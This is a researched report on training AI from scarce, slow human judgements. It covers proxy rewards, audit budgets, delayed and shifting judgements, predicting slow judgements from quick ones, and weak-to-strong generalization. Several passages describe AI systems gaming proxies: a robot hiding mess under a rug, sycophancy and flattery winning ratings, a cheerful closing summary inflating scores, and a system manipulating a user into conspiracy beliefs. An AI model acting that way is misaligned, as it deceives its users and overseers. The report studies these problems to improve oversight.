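# Training AI on Judgements That Take Hours: Extrapolating from Limited Human Feedback

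## The problem of a reward that takes hours to judge

Developers train many AI systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For much useful work, the score that matters most is a person's opinion formed over hours, which is impractical to collect for every attempt. Developers therefore train on signals that are easier to collect, and the difficulty is predicting the person's opinion from them. Researchers usually treat this as part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems when careful supervision is scarce.

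*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional robot that cleans offices. Its intended objective is how happy the user would be with the work after inspecting it closely for a few hours. But the robot may clean thousands of rooms in training, and no user will spend hours inspecting each one. Training can instead rely on two quicker checks, whether the user seems happy on walking in and whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These usually agree with the long inspection, but they miss a mess under the rug, which would annoy the same user on finding it an hour later.

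Lost property is a subtler case. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. It can be sure about an object by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about everything it picks up. Amodei and colleagues distinguished this from the case of a designer who writes down the wrong objective. Here the designer knows the right objective, or at least knows whom to ask, but it isn't practical to ask often. The harm comes from what they called "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

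### What training needs from a score

A thermostat example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the basic terms. The thermostat has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, here whether to turn the heater on at a given temperature. Its *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise, which is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, such as heating the room for a night. Reinforcement learning repeats the episodes and shifts the policy towards actions that earned reward. At first the heater goes on and off at random, but after many episodes it goes on when the room is cold. Determining the reward takes no human effort here, because a thermometer supplies the reading.

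With a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. In the standard setup, an episode is one prompt and one reply, and the whole reply gets a single reward. No instrument can measure whether a reply is good, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people to compare replies, and fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score a person would give. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. People don't need to review any replies during this last step.

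The reward model is a *proxy* for the *true reward*, the score the developer wants to raise. Developers use the proxy because it is easier to obtain and tends to agree with the true reward. How well the two agree depends on what people were asked. For instance, a chatbot that learns from quick approval may become sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them even when that makes its answers less accurate.

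*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, illustrates how much training a limited number of human judgements has to support. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Half of those prompts were 64 tokens (a few dozen words) or shorter, so a labeller could read and rank the replies in one sitting. A reward model trained on these rankings then scored 256,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

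### What the slow score would cost

Suppose each episode takes a qualified person three hours to judge, and training takes 100,000 episodes, well under half the number used for InstructGPT. The judging would take 300,000 hours, or 150 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year.

Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to grade AI systems' work, claims to pay them an average of $86 an hour, according to Angelo (2026), *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*. At that rate, the 300,000 hours would cost $25.8 million, which is a lot for one training run, though not an impossible sum for a large AI company. It equals roughly thirteen days of the payments Mercor claims to make to its experts, about $2 million a day. But developers run training many times, and some tasks need judges with expertise that only a few hundred people in the world have.

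The obvious way to save labour is to check only some of the episodes. The total hours are then *N* × *a* × *h*, where *N* is the number of episodes, *a* is the *audit rate* (the fraction that get a thorough *expert check*) and *h* is the hours per check. Checking 1% of the 100,000 episodes takes 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work, and costs about $258,000 at Mercor's rate. It also leaves 99,000 episodes without a true reward. An ordinary learning algorithm could learn from the other thousand alone, but Amodei and colleagues expected that to be very slow. They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which also uses the unscored episodes, and mentioned distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning as other approaches.

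### Why the verdict comes late

"It takes hours to judge" can describe several different troubles, and money does not cure them all.

Sometimes people have too little time to inspect what they are judging. A couple who view a flat for fifteen minutes might like the light and miss the damp behind the wardrobe, which a surveyor would find in an afternoon. The couple's *fast judgement*, made in minutes on first sight, differs from the *slow judgement* they would reach after a long inspection only because of the hours of work that inspection takes.

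In other cases the consequences have not happened yet. If a gardener plants an apple tree in November, an expert could examine it all day without learning whether it will survive the frosts in March. More inspection improves the forecast, but only a *delayed judgement*, one that somebody gives after living with the result, can take into account whether the tree survived.

Early and late verdicts can also conflict because the person changes in the meantime. Someone gives up sugar in tea, finds the first week's cups nasty, and two months later can't stand tea with sugar in it. The drinker's palate has changed, but they haven't discovered anything about the tea, and waiting longer won't settle which verdict a developer ought to train on. If an AI system's output helps to change the person, training on the late verdict can also favour a policy that alters the judge over one that improves the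 work.

The cleaning robot might hide a mess under the rug, use a solvent that ruins the varnish over the next month, or clean so poorly for so long that the user stops expecting a tidy office. A few hours of inspection would catch the mess under the rug but probably miss the rest.

### Work that nobody could judge

The discussion so far assumes that a competent person could judge the work given enough time. Much research on scalable oversight drops this assumption. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More time might not help people judge such systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives that definition alongside the one from 2016, which concerns making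 effective use of limited human oversight. This report covers the 2016 problem.

The border between them is not sharp. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research questions that remain matters of judgement even when divided into smaller parts, some of which experts disagree about. A three-hour check of such work yields one expert's opinion, and another expert might reach a different one in the same time, so treating either opinion as the true reward is a simplification.

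### Oversight as a budget

Most of the practical problem involves actions that people could judge given enough time, according to Buck Shlegeris (2024) in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He describes an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand if they investigated for long enough, but they can't do that for all of them. Shlegeris thought this situation more central than the one discussions of oversight tend to feature, in which a very powerful AI's actions have properties too subtle for any human to grasp.

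Shlegeris argued that a developer has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, and that this determines how subtle a fault reviewers can detect. He expected much of the danger to come from early transformative models that are not far above human ability. A company that spent its whole budget examining one dangerous action by such a model would very probably understand the action, but it will spend only a tiny fraction of that. He conceded that for arbitrarily subtle actions, there is no practical difference between work that would cost more than the entire project to check and work that nobody can check.

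One example, from the discussion under the post, is an AI that adds a feature to a program, runs some tests and submits the code. A reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it introduces a security hole, perhaps by reading the full record of what the AI did. The reviewer only needs to judge how good this solution is and doesn't need to know the best possible one.

Shlegeris also distinguished two ways oversight can fall short. Throughput is too low when the budget buys too few labels (a label is whatever the oversight process produces, such as a score or a preference). Latency is too high when labels arrive too late, which leaves AI agents idle while they wait for a review and makes training work worse if it depends on fresh scores. InstructGPT's training illustrates why latency deserves separate attention. Its developers used 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, which makes 500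 batches. If 512 experts had each spent three hours scoring one episode, and each new batch had waited for the last one's scores, the run would have taken 250 working days at two batches a day. Hiring more experts would not have shortened it unless they had divided the work of checking each episode.

The same post raises a more hopeful possibility. If larger models learn more from each example, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and pay much more for each. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this trade-off on yes-or-no questions about text. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels from a much smaller model and then on accurate ones, assuming that a cheap label cost a tenth as much as an accurate one. When the budget could buy at most 64 accurate labels, buying only cheap ones worked best.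 From 256 to about 1,000, a mixture worked best. At 1,024 and above, the cheap labels were no longer worth buying.

As Shlegeris had guessed, it was easier to draw out what a larger model knew. On a broad multiple-choice exam, 256 or even 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably draw out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, while the same numbers drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter version knew. Mallen and Belrose called the evidence on scale weak, and their setting was easier than the cleaning robot's because the questions were fixed and had right answers. Under reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new work in response to the scores, and training can reinforce work that exploits an error in a quick score.

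### What happened when the code arrived faster

Software development already has the shortage that Shlegeris described. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of that volume arriving. It covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it into the code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI tools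 in different months, He and colleagues could use a staggered difference-in-differences design: they measured the change in each developer's output after adoption and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

The average active developer's output about doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of the rise. The study's preferred, more conservative estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. The strain on reviewers is clearer, since the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, roughly doubling the load on each reviewer.

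| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. So the amount of slow judgement hardly changed, and most of the extra work was judged quickly or by a machine.

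He and colleagues checked whether the code got worse by looking at what happened after merging, which is a crude kind of delayed judgement. Reversions, where a developer undoes an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the fortnight after merging AI-written code. They treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since such "short-horizon proxies" miss defects, incidents and the cost of maintaining the code later.

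The data on reversions needs even more careful interpretation. Reversions per developer rose by 1.4 times at the usage levels of April 2026, and their share fell only because other pull requests increased faster. The AI-written portion of the code grew most steeply after November 2025, so much of it had been in use for only a few months when the data ended. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and people at the company were reading less of it.

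## How a judgement made after hours differs from one made at once

Amodei and colleagues wanted to train the cleaning robot on how happy its user would be after hours of inspection. For a system that people work with, "how happy after hours" can mean several things. Suppose someone spends an afternoon writing a grant application with an AI assistant. A developer could add up how each minute felt, ask for a rating out of ten at the end of the afternoon, or wait to ask until the funder replies. These measures can rank two assistants differently, so the developer has to pick one before trying to predict it.

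### Feelings at the time and the rating afterwards

The first two measures are both reports of what *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls *experienced utility*, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is. People can report it in real time (instant utility) or when they look back (remembered utility). Experiments show that remembered utility does not approximate the sum of the instant reports.

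Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students do two trials, half of them in the opposite order. In one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed by about a degree, which most still found unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Seventeen of the 22 knew that it had lasted longer, but this had little bearing on what people chose. Kahneman and colleagues considered the choice a mistake and doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept the hand in.

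They explained the result with what psychologists now call the *peak-end rule*, which says that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. Its length has little effect on their judgement, which is known as *duration neglect*. In an earlier experiment they describe, people read ratings of someone else's discomfort, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, and judged how bad the whole experience had been.

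| Ratings | Sum | Average of peak and end | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 | 4.75 |

The second series contains more discomfort, yet people judged it much less unpleasant. The peak-end rule predicts this, but so does the plain average of the discomfort, which is also lower in the second series. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from such research and found that the peak and end predicted later evaluations well, with a correlation of 0.58. The overall average did about as well, and duration had essentially no effect. It is safer to conclude that a later rating behaves more like an average than a total.

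A rating can therefore improve even if most of the experience does not. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes before removing it, which was less painful than the usual ending. Those patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort of the procedure at 4.4, against 4.9. The worst pain was about 8 in both groups, and average pain over the whole procedure hardly differed.

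An AI system trained on ratings given at the end of a session could earn reward in a similar way, perhaps by ending a frustrating afternoon with a cheerful summary of what it had achieved. Half a point out of ten is a small gain, but reinforcement learning can pick up small differences in reward if they are consistent.

*Mental effort and discomfort* reports the same pattern for a demanding mental task, which is closer to working with a chatbot than a colonoscopy is. The average, the peak and the end all helped to predict how people remembered the task, while the real-time total did not. But according to research cited in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the influence of peaks and ends weakens between three and seven weeks after the experience. When people looked back on ordinary days, their average feeling, weighted by time, predicted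 their evaluations best, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects also depended on whether researchers asked a general question or a more specific one. A cheerful ending may therefore distort users' judgements less after long, mild sessions than after short, difficult ones.

### Ratings before and after acting on an answer

Neither the sum of the afternoon's feelings nor the rating at five o'clock can reflect the funder's reply, because it comes later. Capturing its effect requires asking for another rating after the reply arrives, which researchers have rarely done with chatbots.

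Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect ratings of a chatbot conversation at two different times. When someone's conversation falls under one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, a pop-up asks for ratings on five-point scales. BITE then checks the emails the person opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the person the old conversation and asks for new ratings. For example, a hotel's booking confirmation might trigger this after a chat about holidays.

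Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and 71 of them received a second set of ratings, on average 44 hours after the first. Many ratings changed, mostly for the worse.

| What people rated | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
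| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. Only the p-value for trust is below the customary threshold of 0.05. The p-values look too high for the counts, though. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent coin tosses, the chance of their all going the same way would be less than one in a hundred million, yet the p-value for clarity is 0.068. Presumably the tests compared people rather than conversations, which would be sensible because one disappointed person can lower a dozen ratings, but this leaves at most eight data points. With five kinds of rating tested, a single result just under 0.05 is weak evidence that trust in chatbots generally falls after use.

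A sample this small is better suited to showing that such revisions happen and how they come about. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. The participant's *delayed judgement* drew on a fact that the *fast judgement* had lacked. Another participant raised the chatbot's scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers for a school project. The repeated surveys themselves also made one person more wary of the chatbot's tendency to agree.

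Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the later ratings reflect better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once it is known. Suppose a chatbot recommends a flight and the airline's pilots then go on strike. The traveller may rate the advice lower, even though it was sensible when the chatbot gave it. A matching email also doesn't prove that the person acted on the answer. A larger study would give a better estimate of how often people revise their ratings, but it would need an independent record of outcomes to find out how often those revisions were right.

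### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A repealed policy is easy to recognise once a colleague points it out, but some effects of an AI system are much harder to see, even after hours of use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programmers could tell how much AI sped them up. The study came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

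Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut the time a task took by 24%, and after the study they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers' first estimate was therefore off by 43 percentage points, and many hours of first-hand experience moved it by only four. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with those in economics predicting a saving of 39% and those in machine learning 38%.

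The developers had some sense of how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The measured result also came from times they reported themselves for each task, yet when averaged over tasks assigned at random, these times contradicted their overall impression.

A likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it prompting the system, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Some said this took less effort, and they may have assumed it also took less time.

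METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

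People's estimates of their own gains remain hard to trust. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. There are no measured gains to check these estimates against, but seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who were more familiar with the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, which might mean they had corrected for the bias or overcorrected.

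If a company in early 2025 had trained a coding assistant on how much time such developers thought they had saved, it would have rewarded the assistant for a benefit that did not exist. Asking the developers again a month later might not have helped, because they needed a comparison with tasks done without AI. Collecting that comparison took a randomised trial, which no one could run for every *episode* of training.

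### If the system changes the judge

No trial could show which of the tea drinker's two judgements on sugar is right. When an AI system causes such a change of taste, choosing which judgement to train on also decides which kinds of influence training will reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she asks it to forget her earlier request and order her some. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, since that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she gave the first instruction.

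To describe such cases, they give the person a changeable *cognitive state*, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the action can also change θ. If some *policy* is best under every state the person could reach, that policy is the clear choice. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which state's evaluations to use.

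In another of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first exposure −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further exposure +100. If the system is trained to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, showing him the theories scores the same as doing nothing after two steps, and higher from the third onwards.

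Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What the system may do | What it rules out or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Make the person easier to please, if later approval outweighs early dislike | Influence that doesn't pay off within the period counted |
| The person at the end | Use any influence that ends in approval, including manipulation | Whatever the final self would regret |
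| The person at the start | Hold the person to their first preferences, or pursue a goal they will come to hate | Changes of mind, even legitimate ones, that the first self would not have valued |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Exert influence that this unassisted self would favour | Helping the person's values to improve further than they would have alone |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | Help in ways that leave the person's preferences on their natural course | All influence, including the good kind, and sometimes any action whatever |
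| The person now, looking one step ahead | Exert influence that pays at once, as clickbait does | Plans that take longer to pay off |
| One chosen version of the person | Whatever that version favours | Whatever that version opposes; someone must also justify the choice |
| Every version the person could become | Exert influence that every version finds at least as good as inaction | Anything that one version finds worse than inaction, which can leave only inaction |

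Training on a user's own *slow judgement* or delayed judgement uses the second answer, the person at the end. This is appealing because people often learn more and think better with time, as the BITE participant did on hearing about the repealed policy. But it gives their earlier selves no say. For Bob, the manipulation is rewarded after a single step, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for chatbots resembles this answer too, since people compare replies after reading them, and a model can earn reward by winning them over with flattery or an authoritative tone.

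Going back to the first self's wishes does not always help. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

Changing how far ahead the system plans also has mixed effects. A system that planned only two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob under the first answer. But clickbait gets attention at once and loses the user's trust later, so training discourages it only if the system plans further ahead. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

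We also can't tell from the scores alone which influence is legitimate. A child who hates the first piano lesson and loves every later one could have the same scores as Bob, and many parents would approve of that influence. The eighth answer is meant to avoid this dispute by requiring every version of the person to agree, but for Bob it permits only inaction, and it would also forbid the piano lessons.

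Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single answer will suit every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without settling the question. Some cases seem easier. When the robot's user has come to expect a messy office, a visitor's careful inspection would be a better guide than the user's contentment. Relying on the visitor, in the table's terms, puts one chosen judge above the user, and the developer would have to explain why the visitor's standards should prevail in someone else's office.

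## Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Even after a developer has settled whose judgement counts and when, most episodes will never receive that judgement. But the developer can collect many quick judgements along with a few slow ones, and train a model to predict the slow judgement for the other episodes. In the office, this might mean asking for a first impression of 10,000 rooms and a long inspection of 100 of them, then estimating the result of a long inspection for each of the others. Economists do something similar when they predict a long-term outcome from a short-term measurement, known as a *surrogate*.

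Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, stated this as a formal prediction problem and collected data to test it. In their set-up, people give the probability that a statement is true and can revise it as they get more time. Each judgement is written *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the question *q*, the user *u* and the time *t*, which is 0 for a fast judgement, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. The model trains on all three kinds, but only slow judgements count in the test. If *T* is the set of question-and-user pairs held back for testing, and *ĥ* is the model's prediction, the error is

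(1/|*T*|) × Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]², summed over the pairs in *T*.

If a model predicts 0.6 and the person's considered opinion is 0.9, the squared error is 0.09. The target is the person's opinion, so a model that correctly predicts a mistaken opinion has zero error.

### Fermi questions and political claims

The experiment used two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, people had to estimate whether one quantity is smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists and could search the web. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated these claims.

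| | Fast | Medium | Slow | People | Questions | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 15 seconds | 60 more | 180 more | 619 | 2,379 | 18,577 |
| Politifact | 30 seconds | 90 more | 360 more | 594 | 1,769 | 7,974 |

Volunteers made all of the judgements, over 25,000 in total. Many people's fast judgement was 50%, and they grew more confident in one direction or the other as they got more time. People who were confident at the start were less likely to change their minds.

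Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow judgements in the training data to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. "Light" masking left a slow judgement for 10% of the question-and-user pairs, and "heavy" masking left one for 3%. The researchers then tried several standard methods, mostly borrowed from *collaborative filtering*, which predicts how someone will rate a film from the ratings of similar people.

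| Mean squared error | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, 3% | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Collaborative filtering (nearest neighbours) | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
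| Always guessing 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

With all the slow labels, the best method had 29% less error than always guessing 50% on Fermi questions, but only 10% less on political claims. With 3% of the slow labels, the reductions were 19% and 7%. Roughly two-thirds of the gain remained, which is encouraging for the general idea, though the gains were small even with all the labels.

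The last two rows come from models that were given the correct answers. One predicted that everyone would reach the truth with full confidence, and it did much worse than guessing 50% because people often remained unsure. The other predicted the average answer that people gave to true statements or to false ones, whichever applied, and it did far better. So knowing the right answer helps to predict a person's judgement only when combined with some idea of how people answer.

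The test provides limited evidence about first impressions, because the methods usually had to predict someone's slow judgement from other people's answers. For each slow judgement in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's medium judgement of that question, and 80% of the time they removed the fast one as well. A developer who had asked the user for a first impression of every room would have more information to use.

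### Why the results disappointed

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor testing ground, and blamed three features of it.

One problem was that fast and slow judgements were too similar. Slow judgements were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. This is not very surprising, since the time limits were just over four minutes for a Fermi question and eight for a political claim. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that co-ran the study, had described slow judgements that might take five hours each. The researchers recommended tasks that need more research and where each bit of extra work improves the answer a little. A better language model can't make up for judgements that are too similar, because the missing information has to come from people who spend longer on the question.

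They also couldn't distinguish differences between people from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the data were consistent with the best two-thirds of them being equally accurate. A method that looks for similar users can't help when the data don't show how users differ. More answers per person would help, and so would richer ones, such as a written review instead of a probability.

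Better models don't remove this problem either, at least where people differ in taste. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method in which a language model labels examples without human help by looking for labels that fit together. The model did no better than chance at picking the favourites of an invented reader who always prefers poems that mention the sun. Likewise, a robot can't work out from general knowledge that a particular user hates having the pens on the desk rearranged, so it needs some judgements from that user.

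The remaining problem was that the methods ignored what the questions were about. The Bayesian regression, which did best overall, pooled everyone's answers to a question without considering its wording or who had answered, so it could predict nothing about a question that nobody had answered yet. The researchers tried adding language models, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models overfitted, learning the quirks of the training examples.

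Capable language models have largely removed this last obstacle, because they can read a new question, and often answer it, without training on thousands of similar ones. The table suggests that this could reduce error considerably on political claims, where a method that used the truth and the average response to it had an error of 0.112, against 0.123 for the best method without the answers. A model would still have to estimate how unsure people will be, and what it finds difficult is a poor guide to what they find difficult. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions that thousands of language models got wrong with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and found little correlation on most datasets.

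### Splitting a budget between cheap and accurate labels

Mallen and Belrose set the cost of an accurate label at ten times that of a cheap one, and also reported the best way to split each budget between the two. They call a budget *quantity-dominant* if it is best spent entirely on cheap labels, *quality-dominant* if entirely on accurate ones, and *mixed* if on a combination of the two.

The table below gives the best accuracy reached at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions on which guessing would score 50%. Each budget is measured as the number of accurate labels it could buy. The numbers of labels are approximate because they are calculated from the best shares reported in the paper, which are rounded to the nearest tenth.

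| Budget | Cheap labels | Accurate labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| 65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| 257 | 1,220 | 135 | 77% |
| 1,025 | 420 | 983 | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

Suppose a long inspection of an office takes three hours and a short one takes 18 minutes. A budget of 257 long inspections is 771 hours, or about $66,000 at Mercor's rate. Following the table, the developer would spend 405 of those hours on 135 long inspections and 366 on 1,220 short ones. The short inspections would supply nine in ten labels but use slightly less than half the budget. At four times the budget, they would use only about 4% of it.

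In a variant called *uncertainty sampling*, Mallen and Belrose first trained the model on cheap labels, then bought accurate labels for the examples on which its prediction was closest to 50%. At the budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error. A practical drawback is that the experts can't start until the first round of training has finished.

A first impression takes seconds, so in the office a careful judgement could cost several hundred times as much. Mallen and Belrose varied the price of cheap labels and found that the overall pattern changed little. The quality of the cheap labels had a larger effect, because better ones left less to gain from mixing in accurate labels. Two limits of the experiments matter more for the robot. First, they did not test how to reach reliability above 99%, which a developer might want for rare but serious faults.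 Second, the cheap labels came from a small language model, whose errors may be unlike those of a hurried person. For example, hurried people might all fail to look under the rug, in which case collecting more of their judgements would not reveal the mess there.

The developer can also use the long inspections to correct statistically for the average error in the quick scores. This requires choosing at least some of the rooms at random.

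### Learning from a weaker judge

A model trained on unreliable labels can turn out more accurate than the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

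(large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct labels − small model).

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on weak labels, the large model has recovered half the gap using the weak labels. In this report, the weak labels correspond to fast judgements and the correct labels to slow ones.

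The large model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot from text. The labels mainly need to show which task to do, which they can do even if some are wrong. On a range of language tasks, a GPT-4-sized model trained by a GPT-2-sized one typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were worst on the task closest to the robot's problem, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, as a reward model does. There the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

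The large model can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, it should end up imitating the teacher perfectly and doing no better. They saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large, as the reward model's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Collecting more quick judgements can therefore do harm if they share the same errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have prevented some of the decline, but finding that moment required correct labels.

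Burns and colleagues also thought that real human supervision might be harder to improve on than their experiment suggests. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may easily imitate human errors, but there was no particular reason to expect them to be good at imitating a small model.

Theoretical work since then has mostly identified the conditions for success. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the student should not train on its labels for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its mathematical model, a student trained briefly on weak labels does not converge on the right answer however much data it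 gets, because its earlier training and the labels are both biased, and combining them does not generally cancel the biases. One response is to use fewer weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model identify when it needs them, although this relies on the model correctly judging which questions it can answer without them.

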